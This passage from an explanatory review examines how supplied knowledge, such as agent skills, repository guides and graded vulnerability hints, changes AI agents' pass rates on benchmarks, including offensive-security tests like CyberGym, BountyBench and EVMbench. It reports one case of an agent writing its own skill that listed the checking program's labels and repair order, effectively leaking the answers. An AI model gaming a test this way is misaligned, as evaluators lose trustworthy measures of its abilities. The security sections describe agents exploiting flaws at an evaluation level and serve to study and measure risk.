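The records of individual runs are more persuasive. One task asks for an exam timetable and allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, which searches for an exact optimum and is hard to set up. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one failed run, it left terms out of its formula, corrected the mistake, and then spent the rest of its time debugging the search. In a successful run without the skills, it used a simpler method that improved the timetable gradually. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. When its solver stopped in one run, it switched to a simpler method and checked the result. The advice in the skills was sound, but DeepSeek couldn't carry it out, and trying to follow it led DeepSeek away from an approach that worked.

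### Wording, choice and order

If a skill overburdens an agent, writing it differently might help. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (May 2026), Xu and Wu rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways: only principles and decision rules, a procedure, the procedure with a worked example, and a concrete checklist. Two models then attempted every task five times with each version, with the original skills, and with no skills.

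| Skills available | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Having any version of the skill raised the pass rate by 18 to 36 points. Switching from principles to a checklist raised it by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and lowered it by 6.7 for DeepSeek, and the worked example added about one point. None of these differences between versions was statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points, so wording may still matter, but much less than having the skill. The principles worked about as well as the checklist, which suggests that on these tasks agents mainly needed to know the right approach and could fill in many of the steps themselves.

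GPT-5.5's gain was also about twice as large as on the full benchmark, at 36.0 points with the original skills. Xu and Wu used an earlier version of SkillsBench and only some of its tasks, so the choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference.

Supplying more skills or longer ones doesn't necessarily help more. In SkillsBench, the gain was 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, but there were just five of them. These comparisons are between different tasks, and tasks that need a lot of documentation may be harder to help with.

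Developers who take skills from a public library must also choose among them. Cheng and colleagues took the 23 tasks that came with a single skill and found the five most relevant alternatives for each among 37,596 published skills. In the weakest of three configurations, the agent's pass rate was 14.5% with the top-ranked alternative and 17.4% with no skill. A skill can match the topic but omit the hard part. For a task on making laboratory measurements consistent, the top-ranked skill converted between medical units, but the agent had to know which unit each value was in, and working this out was part of the task. Cheng and colleagues then ranked the alternatives by how many of the required operations each one supported. Pass rates with the new first choices were 4 to 6 points higher than with the old ones. That is only three or four extra successes in 69 runs, so the method needs a test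 on new tasks.

Instructions about order had a clearer effect. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues added a plan that specified which skill to use at each step and which intermediate files to pass on. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the skills alone had raised the pass rate from 44.7% to 52.0%, and the plan raised it to 58.5%. For DeepSeek in OpenClaw, the plan added 11.4 points, more than twice the gain from the skills alone. On a task that involved copying dates and totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 failed every run without the plan but passed all three with it. The plan called for saving the recognised text and the extracted figures separately, and in one run the model went back to the saved text to correct its figures.

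The plan contained no new facts about receipts or spreadsheets, so the agent's earlier failures weren't due to missing facts about either. But people wrote these plans after studying each task, so the plans supplied procedural knowledge and left the agent with less to organise.

### A null result in security exercises

Capture-the-flag exercises are security puzzles in which the solver must break a deliberately flawed program to obtain hidden text, the flag. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 such exercises. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with standard security tools, attempted each exercise three times with each of four amounts of documentation.

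| Documentation | Length in tokens | Successes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

The pass rate rose at every step, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.71). If documentation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 71% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the total gain of 8.9 points runs from −6.8 to +24.6, which includes both zero and the 16.6-point average from SkillsBench. The experiment therefore cannot establish that skills help here, or that they help less here than elsewhere.

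Chacko and colleagues suggest why skills might help their agent only a little. Its tools return structured results within seconds, and the same action always has the same outcome. If the agent misjudges how a program arranges its memory, the debugger shows the true arrangement and the agent can correct itself, so a written warning about that mistake would add little. On this hypothesis, skills matter most where feedback is slow, vague or absent, as in much office and healthcare work.

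Chacko and colleagues have not tested the hypothesis's predictions, but other researchers could. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing the structured results with raw text should increase the gain from skills. The gain should be smaller on tasks where an agent can check its work immediately than on tasks where it learns the outcome late. Notes should still help when they contain something the agent can't learn from the environment, such as a house convention.

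They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, a ceiling effect. The agent passed 77.8% of its attempts without documentation, so no document could have added more than 22.2 points. The result does not look small against that limit, since failures fell from 10 to 6, a normalized gain of 40%, compared with an average of 25.5% in SkillsBench. The data are consistent with the skills working well but most of the exercises being too easy to need them. Testing harder exercises, each with both rich and poor feedback, would separate the two explanations.

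The smart contract experiment counts against a strong version of the feedback hypothesis. There, too, the agent could learn quickly and reliably whether its program had made a profit, yet notes raised the pass rate by 60 points. An agent can learn from a profit figure that its attack has failed, but not what to try next. Quick and reliable feedback therefore isn't enough to replace notes, and may also need to be informative.

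More documentation did not always help on individual exercises either. In one exercise, the solver has to infer a secret from how long a program takes to respond. The agent succeeded in none of three attempts with tool definitions alone, two of three with the templates, and one of three with all the documentation. Lessons from earlier sessions had led it towards an unsuitable technique. Three attempts per condition are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result resembles the exam timetable case.

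### Guides to code repositories

Programmers often add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a project's code repository to tell coding agents how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026). They tested four configurations on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none.

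Files written by the projects' developers raised the pass rate by 2.4 points on average, which could be chance (*p* = 0.21). Model-generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, which could also be chance. Both kinds made the agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by 20% or more.

The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a package manager called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when uv wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the project overviews in most of the generated files did not help them find the relevant code any sooner.

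*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result in July with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The study covered 17 tasks from three projects, with 288 scored runs. With the whole context file always in view, Claude's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence on its own, because Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

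Khatri also read the near misses, attempts that failed only a few tests, and concluded that none was caused by a missing fact. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a refusal. A description of the project would not have corrected that design choice. Khatri reran two of the near misses with and without the files, and the files did not turn any failure into a success.

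The information sometimes changed how an agent worked. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning always in view, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. These figures come from five tasks and may not replicate, but they show how supplied knowledge can be useful without affecting the pass rate.

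Such a file has little to add in this kind of work, for several reasons. An agent can learn much of what an overview contains by reading the code. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave their agents precise task descriptions for the lesser-known projects, and their tests checked whether the code worked, so following a house style earned no credit. They also suggest that models already know the usual tools for Python, the only language in either study. They recommend limiting the files to unusual requirements that the rest of the repository doesn't mention.

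### Customer service and scientific programming

Two earlier benchmarks offered supplied knowledge as an option, though the published comparisons use models from 2024 and 2025. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer service. In its telecom part, the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent must guide the customer through some of the steps. Tian and colleagues, who built the product-cost task, compared the official results with and without a workflow manual on 114 telecom problems. The manual raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 34.2% to 51.8% and o4-mini's from 42.1% to 59.4%. These are normalized gains of 27% and 30%, close to the average in SkillsBench.

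Tian and colleagues also calculate that, with the manual, the two models solved 53% and 57% of the problems they had never solved without it. These figures slightly overstate the manual's benefit, because each model had four attempts at a problem and would have solved some of the failed ones on a fifth or sixth attempt without the manual.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on scientific programming with 80 research problems divided into smaller steps. Scientists wrote background notes, which raised the share of steps solved from 26.0% to 35.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 25.0% to 35.4% for GPT-4o. The true gain may be larger, because *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports that defects in the benchmark had made models look weaker than they were, and background notes cannot help an agent pass a test that rejects correct answers.

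### Which explanations researchers have tested

The evidence is clearest for the configuration, because Cheng and colleagues changed the model and harness while keeping the tasks and skills the same. The average gain ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 points across configurations. They also changed the plan while keeping the skills the same, and this made a difference. Xu and Wu changed the wording while trying to preserve the content, and detected no effect. All of these experiments used SkillsBench tasks, so nobody knows whether the results hold for other work, such as customer service.

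Probably the most important factor is whether a task depends on something the agent can't find or work out for itself. Tian and colleagues built fifteen tasks around private rules, including the product-cost task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed none of 75 attempts without the rules and 51 of 75 with them, a gain of 68 percentage points. Repository guides, which mostly describe what the agent can see for itself, produced almost no gain. This contrast fits the explanation well, but the tasks, models and kinds of document also differed. The direct evidence comes from only the product-cost task, where false rules helped no more than having no rules. Even with the correct rules, Opus failed every attempt on three of the fifteen tasks.

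A high baseline score limits how much an agent can improve, which may fully explain the capture-the-flag result. This limit can't explain the differences between fields in SkillsBench, where natural science had both a high baseline and the largest gain.

The remaining explanations are conjectures. Researchers have not varied the quality of feedback while holding the tasks fixed, shortened an overlong set of skills to see whether the gain recovers, or compared gains with how often a subject appears in a model's training data. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest repeating the repository experiment in programming languages that models have seen less often than Python, which would begin to test the role of training data. If guides help more in those languages, scarce training data would become a much more plausible explanation for the large gains in specialised fields.

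## Choosing how much to reveal to the agent

Most experiments with skills and repository guides compare an agent that has a document with one that does not. Security researchers often reveal information in steps instead. An agent may first get only the software it must attack, then a description of the flaw, then the flaw's location in the code, and finally the developers' fix. If the pass rate jumps between two steps, the agent was probably struggling with the work that the new information made unnecessary.

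### An early result: 87% with descriptions, 7% without

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents on 15 flaws in real software. A one-day vulnerability is publicly known, but some users have not yet repaired it. When given each flaw's description from CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%).

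The descriptions helped only a model that could use them. GPT-3.5 and the open-source models in the same test failed to exploit any vulnerabilities, even with the descriptions.

Fang and colleagues called it fortunate that GPT-4 depended on the descriptions, since an attacker has no description of an unpublished flaw. But in a follow-up paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues showed that a team of agents could exploit real flaws without descriptions. They attributed the earlier failures to a single agent's difficulty in exploring many possible flaws and planning far ahead. The agent's setup therefore probably caused part of the gap between 7% and 87%, and a better setup could have narrowed it without new information.

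A description can name the affected component, the kind of flaw and its cause at once. A single comparison can't show which of these the agent needed, so later tests split the information up.

### How the gain between two levels locates the difficulty

To turn a flaw into a working attack, the agent has to search a large system for a place worth examining, find the faulty code, understand what goes wrong and when, and construct an input or a series of actions that triggers the flaw.

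Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two stages. The agent finds the flaw by itself in a share *s* of cases, and it can exploit a flaw it knows about in a share *c*. If the two are independent, then:

pass rate without the hint = *s* × *c*

pass rate with the hint = *c*

gain = *c* × (1 − *s*)

An agent that finds 20% of flaws and can exploit half of those it knows will pass 10% of the time. A hint that reveals the flaw raises this to 50%, a gain of 40 points. If the same agent could exploit only 2% of known flaws, the hint would raise its pass rate from 0.4% to 2%, a gain of only 1.6 points, even though the agent still misses four flaws in five without the hint. A small gain therefore doesn't show that the flaw was easy to find, and should be reported with the pass rate the agent reaches when given the hint. If that rate is high, the agent had little room to improve, but if it is low,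 the agent is failing at a later stage, where knowing the flaw doesn't help.

Dividing the pass rate without the hint by the pass rate with it gives *s*, which is 20% in both examples. On real tasks the two stages are rarely independent, because flaws that are easy to find are often easy to exploit. The ratio then covers only the flaws the agent can exploit, and gives the share of those it would have found without the hint. That share was one in thirteen for GPT-4 in Fang and colleagues' test.

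### CyberGym's four levels

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built 1,507 tasks from flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards programs with random input until something breaks. In each task the agent must write a proof of concept, here an input that crashes the flawed version of the program. The input must not crash the repaired version, so the test counts only the intended flaw. The information comes in four levels:

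- **Level 0:** the code of the flawed version.
- **Level 1:** also a short description of the flaw.
- **Level 2:** also a crash trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers involved when a known input crashes the program.
- **Level 3:** also the developers' fix and the repaired code.

The step from level 0 to level 1 is larger than the short descriptions suggest. The median description has 24 words, while the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. But Wang and colleagues kept only flaws whose repair notes gave enough detail, such as an approximate location and a cause. In one of their examples, the description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the flaw.

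The levels also correspond to stages in reporting and fixing a flaw. At level 0, nobody has reported it. Level 1 resembles a public report without a working example, and level 2 resembles a more complete report. Level 3 is the period after developers publish a fix but before everyone installs it, when attackers routinely study the fix to learn what was wrong.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands harness reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Adding the crash trace and the fix raised its success rate considerably further. By the ratio above, GPT-4.1 could find alone a little over a third of the flaws it could reproduce from a description. Searching was clearly an obstacle, but the agent still failed more than nine times in ten with the description, so most of the difficulty lay in the work that remained after it knew what to look for.

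Much of the difficulty seems to have been in constructing the crashing input. Two agents that Wang and colleagues examined did best when the known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes. When it was longer than 100 bytes, which was the case for two thirds of the tasks, they succeeded only about 10% of the time. Programs usually process longer inputs in more complicated ways before reaching the flaw.

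García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*. They ran 12 configurations of Qwen models small enough for a single graphics card on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1, three times each. The agents solved 211 of the 360 runs. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the agent named the faulty function and stated the right hypothesis about it. The runs differed in whether the agent turned that hypothesis into a working input. The correct diagnoses are less surprising given how much the task descriptions contain, but they suggest that a more exact location would have helped these agents little. Running the same ten tasks at level 2 would test that.

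#### What level 0 misses

At level 0 the agent is free to look for any flaw, but it passes only if it happens to trigger the intended one. If it finds a different flaw, the repaired version crashes too and the attempt counts as a failure. Across their whole evaluation, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions, and some exposed flaws that nobody had reported. The description at level 1 makes a flaw easier to find and also tells the agent which one counts. The gain from level 0 to level 1 therefore overstates how bad the agent is at searching.

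Counting every genuine flaw avoids the problem but requires checking each one by hand. Wang and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22.

#### Scores since 2025

The best result in Wang and colleagues' original tests was 22.0% at level 1, by GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a sample of 300 tasks. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%. The extra reasoning added 14.3 points with no new information, more than twice what the description added for GPT-4.1.

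Scores at level 1 have since risen steeply. A summary page, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* that scores above 80% had become common on CyberGym and two other security leaderboards, among both open and closed models.

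A score of 83% at level 1 leaves little room for the crash trace and the fix to help, and some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst attributes some of them to harness restrictions and to descriptions that don't match the recorded flaw. It also warns that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. Level 0 would now separate strong models better, but Wang and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks only level 1 results.

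Agents still have plenty of room to improve on tests that reveal little. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack 100 private web systems without source code or hints, and must prove four successive stages of each attack. As of 25 November, the best of 31 configurations, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of the 100. Measuring how much a description helps would require a comparison on the same tasks. The gap between 22% and 83% doesn't measure this, because the systems, the flaws and the standard of proof all differ.

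### BountyBench and AgentCyberRange

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They gave the agent one of four levels of information: nothing, the general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, or the full report. One flaw, classed as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", let a user of an online service delete other people's projects. The class suggests what to look for but not where. From the title, the agent also learns that the bug deletes any organisation's project, which is most of the idea. The full report includes steps for reproducing the flaw.

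Each agent succeeded more often when given more information. GPT-4.1 found none of the 40 flaws unaided but exploited 55% of them with the full reports, given up to three attempts at each. OpenAI's o3 in Codex had the highest success rate without information, 12.5%, and reached 47.5% with the reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a custom harness rose from 5% to 67.5%, the highest rate with the reports. Claude evidently had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them once it had a report.

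In the last step, besides the full report, the agent also gets a program that checks for one particular attack and any details that attack requires, such as the identifier of the project to delete. Part of the rise to 67.5% may therefore have come from knowing exactly what would count as success.

The eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 without information and $18,705 when told the class of weakness. This hint is unusual because an agent could do without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 classes, so someone with enough computing power could run the agent once for each. A hint that an agent can replace by trying a manageable list of possibilities mostly saves computing and supplies very little missing knowledge.

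*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) has two sets of tasks, each with its own levels of information given to the agent. The first set contains 110 flaws in 15 web applications. At level 0 the agent gets only the application's address, at level 1 it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at level 2 it learns the type of flaw on each page. The second set consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, in which the agent must spread from one machine to others. At the lowest level it gets only the entry point. The next level adds a map of the network, and the one after that adds specific known flaws and clues such as where to find leaked passwords.

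On the web tasks, most agents improved substantially at level 1, by as much as 21.8 points. Adding the type of flaw produced smaller, less consistent gains. This suggests that searching was the main obstacle, as does a separate analysis of level 0, where GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws two interactions away from the start page but 11% of those six away. On the networks, by contrast, the map gave several agents little benefit because they still had to work out which machines were weak and how to get from one to the next, and the specific clues helped more.

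With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5's average success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. Allowing three attempts without hints helped nearly as much, with GPT-5.5 succeeding at least once on 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks. An attacker who can try three times would therefore lose less from having no hints than one who can try only once.

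The table shows roughly which work each piece of information removes, given what the agent already has at that level.

| Information | Where agents receive it | Work it removes | Main work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of weakness | BountyBench, second step | Part of searching | Everything else |
| Title of the report | BountyBench, third step | Most of searching, some understanding | Locating, constructing |
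| Full report | BountyBench, fourth step | Searching, locating, understanding and much of constructing | Turning the steps into a working program |
| Vulnerable pages | AgentCyberRange web tasks, level 1 | Most of searching | Locating the weak input, understanding, constructing |
| Type of flaw on each page | AgentCyberRange web tasks, level 2 | Part of understanding | Constructing, some locating |
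| Network map | AgentCyberRange networks, level 1 | Part of searching | Choosing machines, understanding, constructing |
| Known flaws and clues | AgentCyberRange networks, level 2 | Most of searching and locating, some understanding | Constructing a chain of attacks |
| Description of the flaw | CyberGym, level 1 | Searching, much of locating and understanding | Constructing |
| Crash trace | CyberGym, level 2 | Most of the remaining locating | Constructing |
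| Fix and repaired code | CyberGym, level 3 | Most of the remaining understanding | Constructing |

Almost none of this information spares the agent the work of construction. Trouble with construction therefore shows up mainly as failures that remain even at the highest level, and rarely as a jump in success between levels.

### The dispute over finding and exploiting

EVMbench, a test of agents on smart contracts, started a dispute about which kind of work holds agents back. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released it in February 2026, with 120 flaws from 40 code audits. According to Peng and colleagues, who later re-evaluated it, the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The EVMbench researchers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

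Hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which removed 88% of its failures. The agent does not appear to have much trouble with exploitation itself, since it could exploit nearly every flaw once it had a hint.

A breakdown by type of hint makes this less clear. GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% with hints about the mechanism of the flaw, and 95.8% with further "grading-level" hints. (These figures differ slightly from the others, possibly because the EVMbench paper exists in two versions.) If discovery had been the main obstacle, the mechanism hints should have made the larger difference, but 19.4 of the 33.3 points gained came after the agent already knew the mechanism. If the grading-level hints described what the grader would check, as their name suggests, they helped the agent know what result to produce rather than find or exploit the flaw. The evidence that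 discovery is the main obstacle is stronger for repairing flaws, where GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% with the mechanism hints alone.

The comparison between 45.6% and 72.2% is also weak evidence, because the detection score covers all 120 flaws, while the exploit tasks contain 24, which may be easier to find.

#### Zero successes in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues ran their re-evaluation in late February and early March 2026, using 22 real attacks from after mid-February, too recent to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the detection test, identifying the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 incidents on which it was graded. In the exploit test, five agents each had up to six hours per incident to make a net profit on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. Peng and colleagues write that this directly contradicts EVMbench's conclusion.

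The result is evidence against the idea that agents can exploit most of the flaws they find. In the detection test, the same five models identified the flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases. If they did about as well in the exploit test, they found the flaw in around half of the 110 attempts, and those attempts all failed too.

The exploit test gave no hints, so each agent had to find the flaw and exploit it in the same run. Nobody knows how many agents found the right flaw in those runs. The detection scores may overestimate this number, because the grader did not penalise false alarms. An agent that listed twenty suspicious passages, one of them the real flaw, would get full credit for detection. In the exploit test, it would still have to work out which of the twenty to pursue, which is part of discovery.

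The reported reasons for failure also leave it unclear whether the agents lacked knowledge or ability. Agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without finding a strategy. Some gave up after failed transactions or could not chain the necessary steps together, which suggests trouble with execution. Others knew too little about the outside contracts the target depended on. Someone could have supplied that information, so those failures may have come from missing knowledge.

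Peng and colleagues also changed several conditions at once. Their incidents were newer than most of EVMbench's tasks and involved contracts in real use. Agents also had to obtain the funds for an attack and make a profit after costs. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. Each agent had one run per incident, and by the Wilson formula, zero successes in 22 incidents is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%.

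Testing the same 22 incidents at several levels of disclosure would show much more about why agents fail. Agents could receive nothing, then the mechanism of the flaw, then the outside contracts involved, and then an outline of the attack. If success rose sharply once agents knew the mechanism, that would support the EVMbench researchers' view. A sharp rise once they knew the outside contracts would suggest that they had lacked knowledge of the surrounding system. If agents still failed with the outline, execution would be the obstacle. Some failures of this last kind are likely, because in the a16z crypto experiment an agent with notes identified the central flaw in all six cases it failed.

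Both sides may be right about their own tasks. Agents could usually complete an attack on EVMbench's selected contracts once they had enough hints. On the new incidents, something beyond detection stopped them, and the evidence so far doesn't show whether they lacked information or skill.

The answer may also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but finds its progress in discovering flaws unclear, because spending on the search rose along with the number of reported flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The models in the re-evaluation all date from February 2026 or earlier, so its result of zero is weak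 evidence about current models.

### Matching the level to the question

A useful rule is to give the agent what the person in question would have at the time, which depends on both what is public and the person's skill.

To test what an unaided novice could do with the agent, evaluators should give it the target, a plainly stated goal and whatever it could look up by itself. For a flaw that nobody has reported, this means level 0. Once a description is public, level 1 becomes the right test, because a novice can paste the description into the prompt. Once a fix is public, the right test is level 3. Fang and colleagues' 87% figure for GPT-4 is therefore the relevant one for a novice attacking software that its owners have not updated, while their 7% figure is relevant only to flaws without a public description. A novice can also try more than once, so evaluators should report the success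 rate over several attempts alongside the rate for one.

An expert looking for an unknown flaw can't describe it either, but can supply general knowledge, such as the likely classes of weakness, a map of the system and which parts deserve attention. The closest examples of such help are the class of weakness in BountyBench and the network map in AgentCyberRange. Only an expert who had already found a particular flaw, and wanted the agent to do the rest, could give hints about its mechanism. In both cases, fixed hints probably understate what an expert could achieve, because a real user can answer questions and correct the agent during the run. EVMbench and its re-evaluation both ran each agent without such feedback. With it, the score would measure the combined performance of the expert and the agent.

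To estimate the upper limit, evaluators should supply everything short of a finished solution, with a generous budget and several attempts. Success at this level doesn't show whether the agent could have found the flaw itself. Failure is more informative because it suggests that the agent can't construct the attack in that configuration, even with the rest of the work done for it.

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability can therefore start at the level that reveals the most. If the agent fails there, it will probably fail with less information too, and a few runs at a lower level are enough to check that the extra material wasn't hurting its performance, as some skills did. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator can remove one piece of information at a time until the pass rate drops, which shows that the agent needed the last piece removed.

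## Keeping the answers out of the supplied material

An evaluator must keep the answers to the test tasks out of the notes if the goal is to learn whether knowledge of a field helps an agent, rather than how much the agent can do at best. Li and colleagues made this a rule for the skills in SkillsBench.

### One problem, three notes

Suppose a library asks an agent how long readers keep a book on average, and supplies a file of 1,000 loans. The loans in the file average 14 days, but the library's software records each renewal as a return followed by a new loan, so a book kept for four weeks appears as two loans of two weeks. Joining the renewals to their original loans turns the 1,000 rows into 800 loans averaging 17.5 days. An agent that averages the column without joining them answers 14 and fails.

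| Note given to the agent | Work left for the agent | Value for another library's file |
|---|---|---|
| "Library software often records a renewal as a return and a new loan. Join these before measuring how long readers keep books." | Find out how this file records renewals, join them, calculate | Still useful |
| "In loans.csv, join rows with the same card and book when one starts on the day the last one ended. You should get 800 loans." | Carry out the calculation | Useful only if the other file has the same layout, and the count is wrong |
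| "The answer is 17.5 days." | Copy the number | Wrong |

If the general note raises the pass rate, the agent can apply a lesson about loan records to a file the note's author never saw. A rise from the note about loans.csv shows only that the agent can carry out a method someone else worked out, and a rise from the last note shows only that it can read.

A note can be very specific without giving away the answer. If a library's software always dates a renewal one day after the return, a note recording this would be useless elsewhere but correct for every file the library produces. Private conventions like this are legitimate knowledge to supply. A practical check is to change the details of the case and see whether the note is still correct.

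Many real skills are hard to classify as either expertise or test answers. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to include details that the checking program checks and an agent can't infer, such as an exact file format. Such a format is expertise if the profession uses it, but if only the checking program requires it, part of the gain comes from knowing the test.

### Why leaks inflate the gain and contamination can shrink it

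Suppose an agent passes 20% of a set of tasks without notes and 50% with them. If the model saw the answers to 40% of the tasks in training and always reproduces them, it passes those tasks with or without the notes. The notes can then help only with the other 60%, so the gain shrinks from 30 points to 18. If instead the notes contain the answers to 40% of the tasks, the baseline stays at 20% and the gain grows.

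| Situation | Without notes | With notes | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 20% | 50% | 30 | 37.5% |
| Model remembers 40% of the answers | 52% | 70% | 18 | 37.5% |
| Notes contain 40% of the answers | 20% | 70% | 50 | 62.5% |

If the model has memorized a share *m* of the answers, the measured gain is (1 − *m*) times the true gain. The share of failures at baseline shrinks by the same factor, so the normalized gain doesn't change, which is a good reason to report both the raw and normalized gains. This calculation assumes that the memorized tasks are otherwise typical and that the model recalls their answers equally well with and without notes. But notes can also help a model recall a case it has only partly memorized. Contamination then raises the pass rate with notes more than the baseline pass rate, which inflates the gain.

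A leak through the test environment usually works like contamination, because the agent can use it with or without the supplied material. In the a16z crypto experiment, records of the real attacks would have raised the baseline from 10% to 50%.

### Writing and screening the notes

Supplied material is least likely to contain the answers when its author has never seen the test tasks. SkillsBench asks contributors to take skills from public collections or from their earlier professional experience. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, agents instead wrote their own skills. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one for repairing a visually unstable web application while working in the task's environment. The skill named the faulty components, listed every label that the checking program looked for and gave the order of repairs. The agent passed every attempt with this skill and none with the human-written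 one, which contained only general guidance and measuring tools.

The average result would not have revealed this leak. Across three configurations, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, partly because agents often didn't open them. Evaluators need to read the notes behind unusually large gains on single tasks, even when the overall gain looks modest.

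Notes written independently of a test can still be connected to it. SkillsBench contributors submit each task together with its skills, so a contributor could start with a general skill that wasn't written for any particular task, then choose a task that it solves almost completely.

The next control is to screen the notes. SkillsBench bans the following from its skills:

- filenames, paths and identifiers specific to the task
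- constants and other values from the task's specification
- exact sequences of commands that solve the task
- references to particular test cases
- expected outputs

An AI agent checks every submission for such material, and the project rejects tasks that fail. Human reviewers then judge whether the skill would be useful for similar tasks outside the benchmark.

Some of this screening can be mechanical. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skills from practice attempts and has a separate agent audit each draft. The audit flags any string of four or more characters that matches a filename, field or value in the practice data. It also flags scripts that rely on a fixed column without first checking the file's layout, as a script based on the loans.csv note might. Scripts of more than 400 lines also fail, because they are almost always programs that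 solve the whole task.

Such checks can miss an answer written out in words, and they can flag legitimate facts. The 12% overhead in the product-cost task is a constant, but it belongs in the handbook because it applies to every product the company makes. A person has to decide whether a flagged value holds beyond the test task.

Screening should include a skill's title and description, which agents see before deciding whether to open it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent failed every time because it didn't load a correct skill. They rewrote only the description, naming the benchmark task and warning of a specific error, and the agent then passed all five attempts. The new description fixed a real problem with how the agent found the skill, but it would seem to break SkillsBench's rules against task-specific identifiers.

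The task instruction should also be identical in both conditions. If the library agent's instruction included "use the skill for joining renewals", the skill's name would reveal the trap. Even a neutral sentence such as "consult your notes first" could make the agent work more carefully, and the evaluator would mistakenly attribute the improvement to the notes. SkillsBench avoids both problems by never mentioning skills in the instruction.

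### Holding out whole families of cases

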